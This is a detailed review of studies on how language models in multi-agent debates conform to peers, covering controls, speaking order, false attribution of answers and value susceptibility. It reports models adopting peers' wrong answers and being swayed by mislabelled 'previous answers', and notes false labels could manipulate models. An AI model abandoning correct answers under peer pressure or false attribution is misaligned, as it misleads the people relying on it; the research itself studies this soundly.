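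Strict conformity still includes some changes that happen by chance. A model that changes its answer at random half the time will keep its answer in a single self-reflection test half the time. It may then change its answer at random in the stance-only condition and count as conforming. Hao and colleagues also point out the opposite error, in which a random change in the self-reflection test excludes a case where peers might have influenced the model.

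Running the self-reflection control twice would show how large the first error is. Suppose that in 10% of the 3,277 stable cases, the model switched in the second run to an answer a peer had given, without seeing any peer's answer. Peer influence would then account for only about 19 of the 29 points. The researchers ran the control once per case, so the true figure is unknown.

The rate also differs between models, though less than self-reflection does. Calculated from the published counts, it is about 22% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (136 of 621 stable cases) and 39% for Qwen3-Plus (169 of about 437). Rewording the debate prompt without changing its meaning lowered GPT-4o's rate on GPQA-Diamond from 29.2% to 25.6%.

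All of these questions have correct answers, so a peer's answer is evidence that can give a model good reason to adopt it. In the 960 cases of strict conformity, the model switched from a wrong answer to the correct one 349 times, from the correct answer to a wrong one 295 times, and from one wrong answer to another 316 times. A peer's verdict on who is at fault in a family dispute is a different kind of evidence, so the rates may not apply to moral questions.

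### How stable the verdicts on Reddit disputes were

Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not run a self-reflection control in their debates about fault, but they compared each model's first-round verdicts in synchronous debate with its verdicts in three solo runs on the same disputes.

| Model | First-round verdicts that matched a solo verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 85% to 87% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% to 78% |
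| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53% to 54% |

Each model gave its first-round verdict before reading anything by its opponent, so persuasion explains none of the mismatches. Chance explains some of them. The prompts also differed. The debate prompt described the model as an agent that would deliberate with another agent, while the solo prompt described it as a tool for evaluating moral dilemmas.

Gemini was especially sensitive to this difference. It blamed both parties in about 25% of disputes when it judged alone but in only about 7% in the first round of debate. The share in which it blamed only the other party rose from about 27% to 51%. Its three solo runs had almost identical totals, so the shift is more likely due to the new prompt than to chance.

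The way a prompt presents a case can also change a model's verdict when there is no debate. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that superficial edits to a post changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is within the range of variation when models judged identical text more than once. Retelling the same events from another point of view changed 24.3%. A researcher who compares a model's solo verdict with its verdict during a debate could therefore easily mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the opponent.

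The solo runs allow a rough estimate of how many changes might have occurred without any persuasion. Claude changed its verdict in about 282 of its 339 initial disagreements with GPT-4.1. Across all 1,000 disputes, its first-round verdict differed from a solo verdict in about 226. If these mismatches were spread evenly, about 77 would fall among the 339 disagreements, equal to 27% of Claude's changes. If all 226 fell there, they would equal 80%. Unstable verdicts tend to be more common among disagreements, which favours a figure above 27%, but the different prompts inflate the number of mismatches, and a fresh verdict might not match the opponent's. The published data don't allow a much narrower estimate.

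By the same arithmetic, a fresh judgment from GPT-4.1 would have differed from its first-round verdict in about 50 of its 339 disagreements with Claude and 62 of its 464 with Gemini, even if its unstable verdicts were spread evenly. It changed only 31 verdicts against Claude and six against Gemini. GPT-4.1 was therefore more consistent within a debate than between a debate and a solo run, and instability alone could have produced all of its changes.

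One likely reason is that a model in a debate can see its own earlier verdict, while a model in a solo run can't. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qwen3.8-27B gave its chosen option an average probability of 45.9% when it had read only the question, and 93.0% once the text also contained its own answer and the start of the discussion. For Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, the average rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. The paper attributes the rise to the act of stating an answer, not to the debate. A fair baseline for the Reddit debates would therefore show each model its first-round verdict and explanation and have it answer again under the debate instructions.

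### Separating a peer's answer from its reasons

In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, peers' reasons seem to matter much less than their answers. However, the breakdown can credit a switch to the reasons only if the model kept its verdict in the stance-only condition, where it saw the answers alone. If either the answers or the reasons would have been enough to change the verdict, the case counts as strict conformity. The model also saw four peers' answers at once, so the stance-only condition combined the effect of an answer's content with pressure from the number of peers.

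*Who Convinced Whom?* tests answers and reasons separately. The researchers used three small models whose internal probabilities they could read: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Each debate involved three copies of the same model. In the matched self-reflection control, each copy went through the same number of rounds and received the same message in each, but without the other copies' responses.

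Of the 2,400 questions, 800 concern values and moral judgment: 220 moral trade-offs, 100 questions of public policy, 80 cases with a clear moral norm, 200 questions from an existing test called ETHICS, and 200 arguments from an Anthropic study of persuasion. In one trade-off, the model must say whether a school should sort pupils by ability from age 11, which could raise average results but would also widen the gap between the strongest and weakest groups. For 520 of the 800 questions, the researchers set no correct answer and measured only whether the model changed its position.

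Instead of waiting for an answer to change, they measured the adoption margin. This is the log-probability the receiver gives to the peer's answer minus the log-probability it gives to its own earlier answer:

m = log p(peer's answer) − log p(own earlier answer)

To measure the margin, the researchers appended the opening words of a final answer to the text and recorded the probability of each option as the next word. If a receiver gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the peer's 0.3, the margin is log(0.3 / 0.6) = −0.69. If reading the peer's message swaps the two probabilities, the margin becomes +0.69, a shift of 1.39.

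The margin can detect influence too weak to change an answer but, like other log-odds measures, it can make a small effect look large. Suppose a receiver assigns 95% probability to its own answer and 5% to the peer's. A message that shifts the margin by 1.97 multiplies the odds of the peer's answer by about 7, but raises the probability of that answer only to about 27%, so the receiver will usually keep its own.

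The researchers took first-round cases in which at least one peer disagreed and prepared four versions of the message. The first contained the peers' full responses, the second only their final-answer lines, the third their responses without those lines, and the fourth nothing from the peers. They measured each effect as the change in the adoption margin relative to the fourth version. The results for Qwen3.5-9B on the values questions were as follows.

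| What the receiver read | Shift in the adoption margin | Odds of the peer's answer multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| Reasoning without the final-answer line | 1.39 | 4.0 |
| Full responses | 1.97 | 7.2 |

The researchers define the share due to reasoning as the shift from reasoning divided by the sum of the two separate shifts, here 1.39 / (0.60 + 1.39), or 70%. The other two models had similar shares on the values questions, 68% for Gemma and 66% for Llama. Qwen's share varied little by subject, at 66% on knowledge questions and 72% on questions about safety and refusal.

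Deleting the final line doesn't necessarily hide the answer, since an argument against sorting pupils makes it obvious which option the peer chose. Some of the 1.39 shift may therefore come from the peer's stance. In the full version, adding the reasoning to answers that the receiver could already see raised the shift from 0.60 to 1.97. This gain of 1.37 is almost the same as the effect of the reasoning alone, so for Qwen the reasoning did more than reveal which side the peer was on.

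The researchers describe the effects of answers and reasoning as model-dependent in their abstract, but emphasise in the introduction that reasoning has more influence. Their results support both descriptions. Reasoning accounted for well over half of the influence in every model, but the two effects combined differently. For Qwen, they added up almost exactly to the effect of the full message. For Llama, on the values questions, their sum was 1.06 less than the full message's effect, so answers and reasons were more effective together than apart. For Gemma, across all questions, the sum was 0.43 more than the full message's effect. A statement such as "70% of the influence comes from the reasons" is therefore accurate for Qwen but only approximate for the others.

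These results are compatible with the small effect of reasoning in Hao and colleagues' debates, because a shift in log-odds and a count of changed answers are different measures, and the models, questions and number of peers also differed. The comparison shows that there is no single answer to how much the reasons matter, even for debates of the same general kind.

### A wrong answer with four kinds of support

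Reasons make a message longer and give it the form of an argument, and either feature might influence a model regardless of the argument's content. To test this, Hao and colleagues had a single peer present the same wrong answer in four ways. The peer either stated the answer, asserted that it was correct, added text that sounded like reasoning but solved nothing, or gave a plausible but false rationale specific to the question. In the third version, the peer might say that the option suited the overall direction of the question.

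| How the peer presented the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated it | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Asserted that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Added text that solved nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Gave a plausible wrong rationale | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The differences between rows are more informative than the levels. The levels are far higher than in an ordinary debate, because the researchers chose the 500 cases from questions on which peer reasoning had appeared to lead GPT-4o away from a correct answer. They also told the model that it had previously given the correct answer, which was true in only 253 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had originally given the same answer the peer now proposed, so it may have been unusually ready to accept it.

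GPT-4o adopted a peer's wrong answer 13.4 percentage points more often when the peer added empty text than when the peer merely asserted the answer. The same text made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the answer and made little difference to Qwen. In another version of the experiment, with different materials, the increase for GPT-4o was only 2 points.

The specific rationale was more effective than empty text in all three models, by 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Qwen. It was also about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) longer, so length may explain part of the difference. But DeepSeek's lower adoption after the empty text suggests that more text doesn't always persuade. The models seem to respond to what a reason says about the question, and they can do so even when the reason is wrong.

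The most relevant comparison for a value appeal is with empty text. When Model A appeals to personal boundaries, its message names a value, but it also differs from a bare verdict in length and form. If Model B then stops blaming the narrator, a researcher needs to know whether an equally long message that named no value would have had the same effect.

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* includes a comparison of this kind on opinion questions, with newer models. The model read either its peer's argument or a neutral sentence repeated to about the same length, then rated its own earlier position from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). In exchanges where both sides leaned towards disagreement, Qwen3.8-27B rated its earlier position 6.74 on average after the neutral text and 5.81 after the argument. Inkling's average was nearly the same after the neutral text (6.97)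 and the argument (6.84).

In a separate measurement of the same kind of exchange, the probability each model gave to the option it already held fell by 0.3 percentage points for Qwen and 6.0 for Inkling. For Qwen at least, a peer's argument can weaken the model's commitment to what it wrote without changing its answer. Studies will miss this effect if they look only at changes of verdict, and will overstate how far the verdict moved if they look only at the reasons.

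### When the new answer is settled

A receiver that changes its answer usually writes an explanation, which may look like the reasoning that led to the change. *Who Convinced Whom?* tests whether the explanation played that role. The researchers took responses in which a model had changed its answer, cut off the written reasoning at various points, including before the first word, and made the model answer immediately. They then compared that answer with the final answer in its full response.

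| Model | Debate: new answer already present before any reasoning | Self-reflection: the same |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

When Qwen changed its answer after reading peers, the new answer was usually present before it started writing, whereas in self-reflection, without peers, it usually emerged during the writing. On moral trade-offs and the ETHICS questions, the share of changed answers in debate that were present before writing was even higher, at 75% to 78%. The difference between debate and self-reflection was much smaller for Llama, but it persisted in all three models when the researchers compared the two conditions within the same questions.

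Two further tests with Qwen replaced its own reasoning with other text. The pattern held when the replacement was neutral filler of the same length, with 62.9% of the new answers present in debate and 15.6% in self-reflection. Reasoning that Qwen had written for a different question reduced the gap between the two settings to 4.6 points. The researchers present this as evidence that unrelated reasoning largely removes the effect, but most of the narrowing came from self-reflection, where the share rose from about 22% to 48%. In debate it fell only to 52.6%, so more than half of the changed answers were still recoverable after the model had read irrelevant reasoning.

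A third of Qwen's new answers in debate, and about half of Llama's and Gemma's, were not yet present before the model began to write, so working through the question may have contributed to those changes. Even when the new answer was already the most probable one, it may have been only slightly more probable than the alternatives, and the test doesn't show whether different reasoning could have reversed it.

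For the others, the values in the new explanation can't be steps by which the model first reached its answer, because it favoured that answer before writing them. This is another reason not to treat inherited values as the ones that persuaded a model. The problem is unavoidable in the Reddit debates, because the instructions required each model to state its verdict before its explanation, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose models that do not reason at length before answering.

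The values in the opponent's message may still have affected the verdict. When the researchers forced an answer, the receiver had already read everything its peers wrote, including their reasons, and the separate test of answers and reasons indicates that the reasons had most of the influence. Model B might read Model A's appeal to personal boundaries and favour the verdict that no one is at fault before writing anything. Its explanation might then express empathy for both brothers, even though the appeal to personal boundaries had changed its verdict.

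## How much depends on who speaks, when, and how many agree?

When Model B receives an appeal to personal boundaries, its input may also reveal which model wrote the appeal, whether that model spoke first, and how many others agree. Any of these could change Model B's verdict. Suppose Model A always speaks first and usually appeals to personal boundaries, while Model B speaks second and usually appeals to family bonds. If models tend to follow the first speaker, personal boundaries will look persuasive in these debates even if the appeal itself has no effect.

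### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted an equation to the verdicts in their debates to estimate how strongly each model repeats itself and how strongly it follows others. For model m and dispute d, the equation gives every possible verdict v a score in each round:

score(v) = θ(m, v) + φ(d, v) + α(m) · same(v) + γ_prev(m) · n_prev(v) + γ_within(m) · n_within(v)

The probability of a verdict is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of that quantity over all five verdicts. Adding 1 to a verdict's score therefore multiplies its odds by e, or about 2.7. The terms have these meanings:

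- θ(m, v) is the model's general preference for a verdict. GPT-4.1, for example, blamed the other party in 79% to 85% of its first-round verdicts.
- φ(d, v) is the effect of the dispute, since some posts make a particular verdict likely whichever model reads them.
- α(m) is the model's inertia. It counts only for the verdict the model gave in the previous round, where same(v) is 1. For all other verdicts same(v) is 0.
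- γ_prev(m) is conformity to earlier rounds, and n_prev(v) is the number of times other models gave verdict v in those rounds.
- γ_within(m) is conformity within a round, and n_within(v) is the number of models that have already given verdict v in the current round. In synchronous debate this number is always 0.

The table shows the estimates as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| What multiplies the odds of a verdict | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
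|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself gave it in the previous round | 8.31 | 4.39 | 2.76 |
| Another model gave it in an earlier round | 1.30 | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Another model has already given it in this round | 9.20 | 1.03 | 5.21 |

Suppose GPT has an even chance of blaming no one in the case of the brother who asks to move in, so its odds are 1. If one model has already blamed no one in the current round, GPT's odds rise to 9.20, a probability of 9.20 / 10.20 = 90%. Starting from the same even chance, Gemini's probability would rise to 84% and Claude's to 51%. If two models had already blamed no one, GPT's odds would rise to 9.20 × 9.20, a probability of about 99%.

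The equation includes verdicts but not the reasons for them. If the first speaker persuades GPT with a good argument, the estimate of conformity rises just as it would if GPT had simply copied the verdict. "Conformity" therefore includes any persuasion by the values in the first speaker's explanation. To separate persuasion from copying, researchers would need round-robin debates with a stance-only condition.

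The size of the estimates also depends on the form of the equation. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen added a term for what verdicts in the same debate have in common, GPT's within-round odds ratio fell from about 9.1 to 6.2, which would raise a 50% chance to 86% instead of 90%. The models' rankings on inertia and within-round conformity did not change.

### Stubborn in one format, compliant in the other

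GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict in synchronous debate but often followed earlier speakers in round-robin debate, and the estimates show how both could happen. Suppose GPT-4.1 is choosing between verdicts A and B and has no general preference for either.

| Situation | Added to A's score | Added to B's score | Chance that GPT gives B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, round 2: GPT gave A and its opponent gave B | 2.12 | 0.26 | 13% |
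| Round-robin, round 1: its opponent has just given B | 0 | 2.22 | 90% |
| Round-robin, round 2: GPT gave A and its opponent has given B in both rounds | 2.12 | 2.48 | 59% |

In synchronous debate, GPT gives a verdict before it reads anyone else's, and its inertia then makes it harder to persuade. As the second speaker in a round-robin debate, it reads its opponent's verdict before it has one of its own to repeat. In the actual synchronous debates, GPT yielded to its opponent even less often than the first row suggests, partly because its first verdict was usually the one it tends to prefer.

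When Claude spoke first and GPT second, nearly 90% of debates ended in round 1, so GPT gave most of its answers in that setting before it had committed to a verdict. The high within-round estimate may therefore reflect this lack of prior commitment as much as the timing of the peer's verdict.

When GPT spoke first and Claude second, only about 40% of debates ended in round 1. The two models had agreed on 66.1% of disputes when neither could see the other's answer, so Claude agreed with GPT less often after reading its verdict. Claude may have been reacting against GPT's answer, or the slightly different instructions for round-robin debate may have changed the verdicts. This difference is not apparent from Claude's odds ratio of 1.03, which suggests that earlier speakers hardly affect it.

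A more detailed version of the equation adds terms for cases in which a peer gives the verdict that the model gave in the previous round. In this version, a peer's new verdict slightly lowers the odds that Claude will give that verdict (an odds ratio of about 0.8), but Claude is much more likely to repeat its earlier verdict if a peer adopts it. This version fits the data considerably better than the one behind the published odds ratios, even after a penalty for its extra terms.

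Gemini changed its verdict in 41.2% of its synchronous disputes with GPT, yet its odds ratio for peers' verdicts in earlier rounds is 0.99. Gemini's first verdicts may have been unstable, and it may have moved to verdicts that it, or most models, would favour for that dispute regardless of its peers' verdicts. But the odds ratio covers both debate formats, so an opposite effect in round-robin debate could also have cancelled out an effect in synchronous debate.

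Claude has the highest estimate for earlier rounds, 0.39. Because the count includes every earlier round, an opponent that gives the same verdict three times adds 3 × 0.39 = 1.17 to that verdict's score, not far below the 1.48 that inertia adds to Claude's own verdict. An opponent may therefore sway Claude by repeating its verdict, and a value that such an opponent favours will look more persuasive than it is.

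Inertia and conformity are not necessarily opposites. DeepSeek-V3.2 had slightly more inertia than GPT-4.1, and an earlier speaker's verdict roughly halved the odds that DeepSeek would give the same one. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in up to 45% of disputes, more than any other model, but often without settling on its opponent's, and 28% to 31% of its debates ended without agreement.

### Speaking first

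With three models, the order of speakers could change the outcome for many disputes. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the debates ended with a verdict blaming the other party, which is the verdict GPT favours. That effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. GPT also changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude. If a study always used the same order, researchers could therefore mistake the first speaker's preferences for the persuasiveness of its values.

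The advantage of speaking first also appears outside moral disputes. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had three models debate 798 multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics and other academic subjects. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, and the team's answer was the majority answer after four rounds. The researchers tried ten pairings of weaker and stronger models and changed only whether the stronger one spoke first or last.

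Influence was measured on questions where the two models had answered differently when working alone and the team settled on one of their answers. The team chose the stronger model's answer in 79.84% of these cases when that model spoke first and in 58.83% when it spoke last. Accuracy was also higher when it spoke first (68.78% against 66.43%). Speaking last reduced the stronger model's influence less when it was much better than the weaker one.

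The difference of 21 percentage points reflects both speaking order and being outnumbered. When the stronger model spoke last, it had read answers from two copies of the same weaker model, which could agree and outnumber it. When it spoke first, the first weaker copy to answer had read only the stronger model's answer. A design with one model on each side would separate the two effects.

Xu and colleagues also found that instructions about personality could offset part of the disadvantage. Telling a stronger model in last place to be less agreeable raised its influence by 9.55 percentage points, and telling it to be more agreeable lowered it by 11.07. An experiment on values would therefore need to give all receivers the same instructions about how readily to accommodate others.

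*Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), a study of simulated hostile debates, also found that the model that spoke first won significantly more than half the time, whichever side it argued. The paper compares this with anchoring, people's tendency to rely too heavily on the first information they receive.

When models answer simultaneously, however, the answers read last may have the advantage. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, varied the order in which each model read its peers' finished answers. On logic and geometry puzzles, debates were more accurate when the correct answers came last. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the gain was 22.8% on both kinds of puzzle.

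The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of order. In a round-robin debate, the first speaker can influence what everyone else writes. In a synchronous debate, the answers are already written, so their order affects only how a receiver reads them. That effect may also depend on the setting. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, with three models per debate, moving the receiver's own earlier answer from after its peers' answers to before them made almost no difference. Researchers can control for both by randomising who speaks first and where each message appears.

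### How far apart the views are

A model that blames both the narrator and the other party in a dispute is closer to blaming only the other party than a model that blames only the narrator. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) measured how this kind of distance affects influence, using 78 moral dilemmas, including one about whether a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three should get a hospital bed first. Eight models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other).

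For seven of the models, the researchers read the probability of each of the seven digits directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't provide these probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from 20 separate answers. They then presented the dilemma again, reminded the model of its earlier answer, and added one or two sentences arguing for a position on the other side of the scale. If the model's answer was 5, for example, the argument might support position 1, a distance of 4.

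The researchers calculated how much of the gap between a model's average answer and the position argued for closed after the argument. If the average moved from 5 to 4 after an argument for position 1, the model closed a quarter of the gap. In six of the eight models, arguments for positions at most 2 points away closed 31% to 50% of the gap, and arguments for positions at least 4 points away closed 7% to 24%. The drop was statistically significant in five of the six. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed the reverse pattern, closing 4% of the gap for near positions and 28% for distant ones. Qwen-2.5 closed about the same share at all distances.

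Qwen-3.7-Max moved about as far toward distant positions as toward near ones. It closed 50% of the gap to near positions, or 1 point on a gap of 2, and 21% of the gap to distant ones, or about 1.05 points on a gap of 5. GPT-4o did move less toward distant positions, roughly 0.35 points compared with 0.6. The percentages therefore show that models are less likely to come close to a distant position, but not that every model moves less when it reads one.

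Models also lost confidence in their own answer without adopting the one the argument supported. When an argument supported a position 4 points away, the probability of Claude Sonnet 4.5's original answer changed by 0.345 on average, but the probability of the proposed answer rose by only 0.002. An experiment that counts only receivers who adopt the speaker's verdict would miss most of this change.

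Arguments for distant positions may be worse, but that is unlikely to explain the whole effect of distance. Wang and Koch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate all 546 arguments for persuasiveness, clarity and fit with the intended position, without showing it the distance. The estimated effect of distance changed by 3% to 19% after they controlled for these ratings, length and emotional tone, though the ratings come from a single model. In a smaller test with 17 factual questions, three of four models showed no significant effect of distance.

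The Reddit verdicts have no numerical scale, but some are clearly closer together than others. When Claude moved from blaming both parties to blaming only the other party, only the narrator's share of the blame changed. Gemini's frequent move from blaming the narrator to blaming the other party reversed the verdict completely. A value that speakers mostly use to support small concessions will appear more persuasive than one they use to demand a reversal. A fair test would compare values on the same change of verdict.

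### Whose view the receiver thinks it is

Wang and Koch also tested whether it matters who is credited with a view. They chose a position that the model had given some probability but had not preferred, and added a line, without any argument, attributing it to the model's own previous answer, the user's, or another AI assistant's. They counted the model as adopting the position if the position then became more probable than the model's original answer.

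| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's | Another AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o adopted a position more than five times as often when the researchers presented it as GPT-4o's own earlier view than when they credited it to another AI. The effect is much weaker in the newer models. The difference was only 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4, although it was still 27 points for Qwen-3.7-Max. In a follow-up with four models, the word "your" accounted for most of the effect.

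*Who Convinced Whom?* found a similar effect with complete messages. The researchers swapped the labels on two texts, so that the receiver saw a peer's answer labelled as its own previous answer, and its own labelled as the peer's. They measured the effect with the adoption margin. Presenting a text as the receiver's own multiplied the odds of the answer that text supported by about 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 for Gemma-4-E4B.

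These results suggest that a model may repeat its verdict because the verdict is labeled as its own, and not only because the dispute still supports it. The inertia estimates for the Reddit debates don't separate these two causes. Swapping the labels in those debates would show how much of GPT-4.1's inertia depends on seeing the earlier answer as its own. False labels could also be used to manipulate models.

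The wording around a view can matter more than its source. Wang and Koch compared a statement that some people found a position reasonable with the instruction "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully." GPT-5.4 adopted the position in 7% of cases after the statement and in 85% after the instruction, although the instruction was only to evaluate it. If one value appeal includes an instruction to consider something and another only mentions it, a difference in their success may be due mostly to the wording rather than the values.

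Tone affected how much agreement models expressed much more than it affected their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, models told to be friendly reported strong agreement with a peer in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies, compared with 9.5% to 19.3% for models told to be hostile, but the models almost always kept their initial choice. Polite agreement in a transcript is therefore weak evidence that an appeal has changed a model's verdict.

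### Track record and professional status

Messages can also contain information about a speaker's competence. *Who Convinced Whom?* gave the receiver the same arguments while describing the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change in the description multiplied the odds of the receiver adopting the peer's answer, calculated from the reported shifts in the adoption margin.

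| Change in the description | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From member of the public to professor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| From poor to strong track record | 1.8 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

Track record influenced all three models more than professional status did, though Gemma did respond to status. A professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description.

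Qwen's answers changed little with the speaker's status, even though its internal activity contained information about that status. From that activity, the researchers could distinguish professors from members of the public with a score of 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Relying on a track record is reasonable when questions have correct answers, because past accuracy is evidence of future accuracy. A good record is harder to define in disputes about fault, where nobody can check the verdicts. Describing a speaker as often right about such disputes might still make that speaker more influential. Experiments on value appeals can avoid this problem by leaving out such descriptions or giving every speaker the same one.

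### How many others agree

In their third study, Wang and Koch placed a model in a group with three peers, all copies of the same model. The model answered a dilemma, the peers argued for positions the researchers had assigned to them, and the model answered again. Between zero and three of the peers argued for the model's first answer. The researchers tested seven models, leaving out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it would have been too expensive to sample repeatedly.

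The researchers counted a model as conforming if the probability of its initial answer was below 50% after the discussion. They classed Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 as less capable and the other five models as more capable.

| Peers on the model's side / against it | More capable models conformed | Less capable models conformed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 0 | 14.5% | 25.9% |
| 2 / 1 | 8.7% | 40.2% |
| 1 / 2 | 7.3% | 69.1% |
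| 0 / 3 | 41.5% | 91.5% |

The less capable models gave way more often with each additional opponent. The more capable models held out against a majority of two to one and gave way much more often only when all three peers opposed them. A single ally reduced the rate at which they gave way from 41.5% to 7.3%. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, who conform to a unanimous group but resist when even one other person dissents.

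Not all of this "conformity" is a response to opposition. In the first row, where all three peers were on the model's side, the more capable models still met the definition in 14.5% of trials. Some supporters argued for a stronger or weaker version of the model's view, so a model could move along the scale without changing sides. A model that was unsure from the start could also fall below 50% with little persuasion. The last row is higher than the first by 27 percentage points for the more capable models and about 66 for the less capable ones.

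Each additional opponent also contributed another argument, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of numbers. The arguments also differed in quality. In a sample of 175 messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated those from peers closer to the receiver's position as more persuasive, with average ratings of 3.96 out of 7 at a distance of 0 and 2.64 at a distance of 6. To compare an appeal to autonomy with one to empathy, researchers would need to hold constant the number of supporters, the number of arguments and the arguments' distance from the receiver's position.

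Wang and Koch warn that capability and recency are confounded in their sample, and that only two models represent the less capable group. The labels also fit some results poorly. GPT-4o, released in 2024, resisted a majority as strongly as the newer models did, but it was among the models most easily swayed by a false claim about their own earlier answers. GPT-5.4 conformed to a unanimous group in 60.2% of trials, compared with only 13.7% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. Greater capability therefore can't fully explain the differences between models, and a researcher can't predict from a model's general ability how much the number of peers will affect it.

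## Which of a model's own values shift most under peer influence?

Peers can change how strongly a model endorses a value, even without changing its verdict on a dispute. Liu and colleagues measured this in *ValueFlow*, and most of their detailed results come from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Its endorsement of preserving one's public image, detachment and being curious changed most, while its endorsement of true friendship, self-discipline and social power changed little.

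### How ValueFlow scores a value

A language model wrote the ten yes-or-no questions for each of the 56 Schwartz values from a short description of the value, such as "likes equal opportunity for all". Answering "yes" endorses the value in seven of the ten questions, such as "Do you feel excited when discovering something new?" for curiosity, and rejects it in the other three.

The model under test answers each question in at most 50 words. Another model, the judge, rates the answer from 0 (an absolute no) to 10 (an absolute yes). Hedged answers get intermediate ratings, such as a 7 for advice to value originality but balance it with wisdom. The researchers reverse the ratings for the three negative questions and average all ten, so a higher score means stronger endorsement.

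To create peer pressure, the researchers used a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that work best. It produced two prompts for each value, one that pushes a model's score towards 10 and one towards 0. The prompt for rejecting equality includes the statement that the peer "very much dislikes Equality". The peers endorsed a value if the receiver's score without pressure was below 6 and rejected it otherwise, so they always pushed against the receiver's own leaning.

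The receiver read five peers' answers to a question and then gave its own. The researchers repeated this at eleven levels of pressure. They asked for an "updated answer", but the prompt included no earlier answer from the receiver. In the Reddit debates, GPT-4.1 followed its peers far more readily when it had no earlier verdict to repeat, so this design may produce larger shifts than a debate in which each model has already answered.

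### Susceptibility

For each value, Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores:

y = βx̄ + c

Here x̄ is the average score of the peers' answers, y is the receiver's score, and c is the part of the receiver's score that doesn't depend on its peers. The slope β is the receiver's susceptibility. At β = 0 the receiver's score doesn't change with the peers' average, and at β = 1 it changes by the same amount. If the peers' average falls from 8 to 4, the receiver's score falls by 3.9 points for a value with β = 0.98 and by 1.1 points for one with β = 0.28.

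Preserving one's public image had the highest susceptibility in Qwen3-8B, at 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.44). Detachment (0.99), being curious (0.89), being influential (0.86) and being independent (0.84) came next. The five confidence intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain, but all five are well above zero.

The averages for Schwartz's ten basic values were as follows.

| Basic value | Mean β | Some of the items in it |
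|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | 0.700 | An exciting life, daring |
| Tradition | 0.679 | Respect for tradition, detachment |
| Achievement | 0.632 | Ambitious, influential |
| Security | 0.624 | Family security, national security |
| Self-direction | 0.617 | Freedom, independent |
| Power | 0.601 | Social power, preserving my public image |
| Conformity | 0.483 | Politeness, self-discipline |
| Benevolence | 0.473 | True friendship, helpful |
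| Universalism | 0.424 | Equality, social justice |
| Hedonism | 0.424 | Pleasure, enjoying life |

Benevolence and universalism form Schwartz's self-transcendence group, which had a mean of 0.447. The other three broad groups had means between 0.605 and 0.617. Liu and colleagues conclude that values that most societies share and regard as central are harder to shift than values tied to ambition, status or circumstances.

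That explanation fits only part of the data. Curiosity and independence shifted a great deal even though they are widely admired, and social power shifted little despite hardly being a shared moral ideal. The group averages also hide large differences, since the power group includes both social power and the most susceptible value.

In the case of the brother who asks to move in, a researcher could classify Model B's appeal to family as benevolence (0.473) or tradition (0.679). How firm the model's commitment looks therefore depends partly on that choice.

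### Differences between models and messages

Susceptibility varied almost twofold between the five models, averaged over all 56 values.

| Model | Mean β | Shift when peers move 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.605 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.562 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.452 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.408 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.325 | 1.3 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that differences in training explain the range, but they didn't test this. They also found that telling Qwen3-8B to give high weight to others' views generally raised its susceptibility, by a lot for some values and hardly at all for others.

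The receiver also moved more when the peers' answers varied, even though the peers' average score was about the same. In one condition, all five peers had the same background (a country and a field of expertise) and wrote nearly identical answers. In the other, each had a different background. Varied answers may have more influence because they give the receiver several reasons, while similar answers mostly repeat one.

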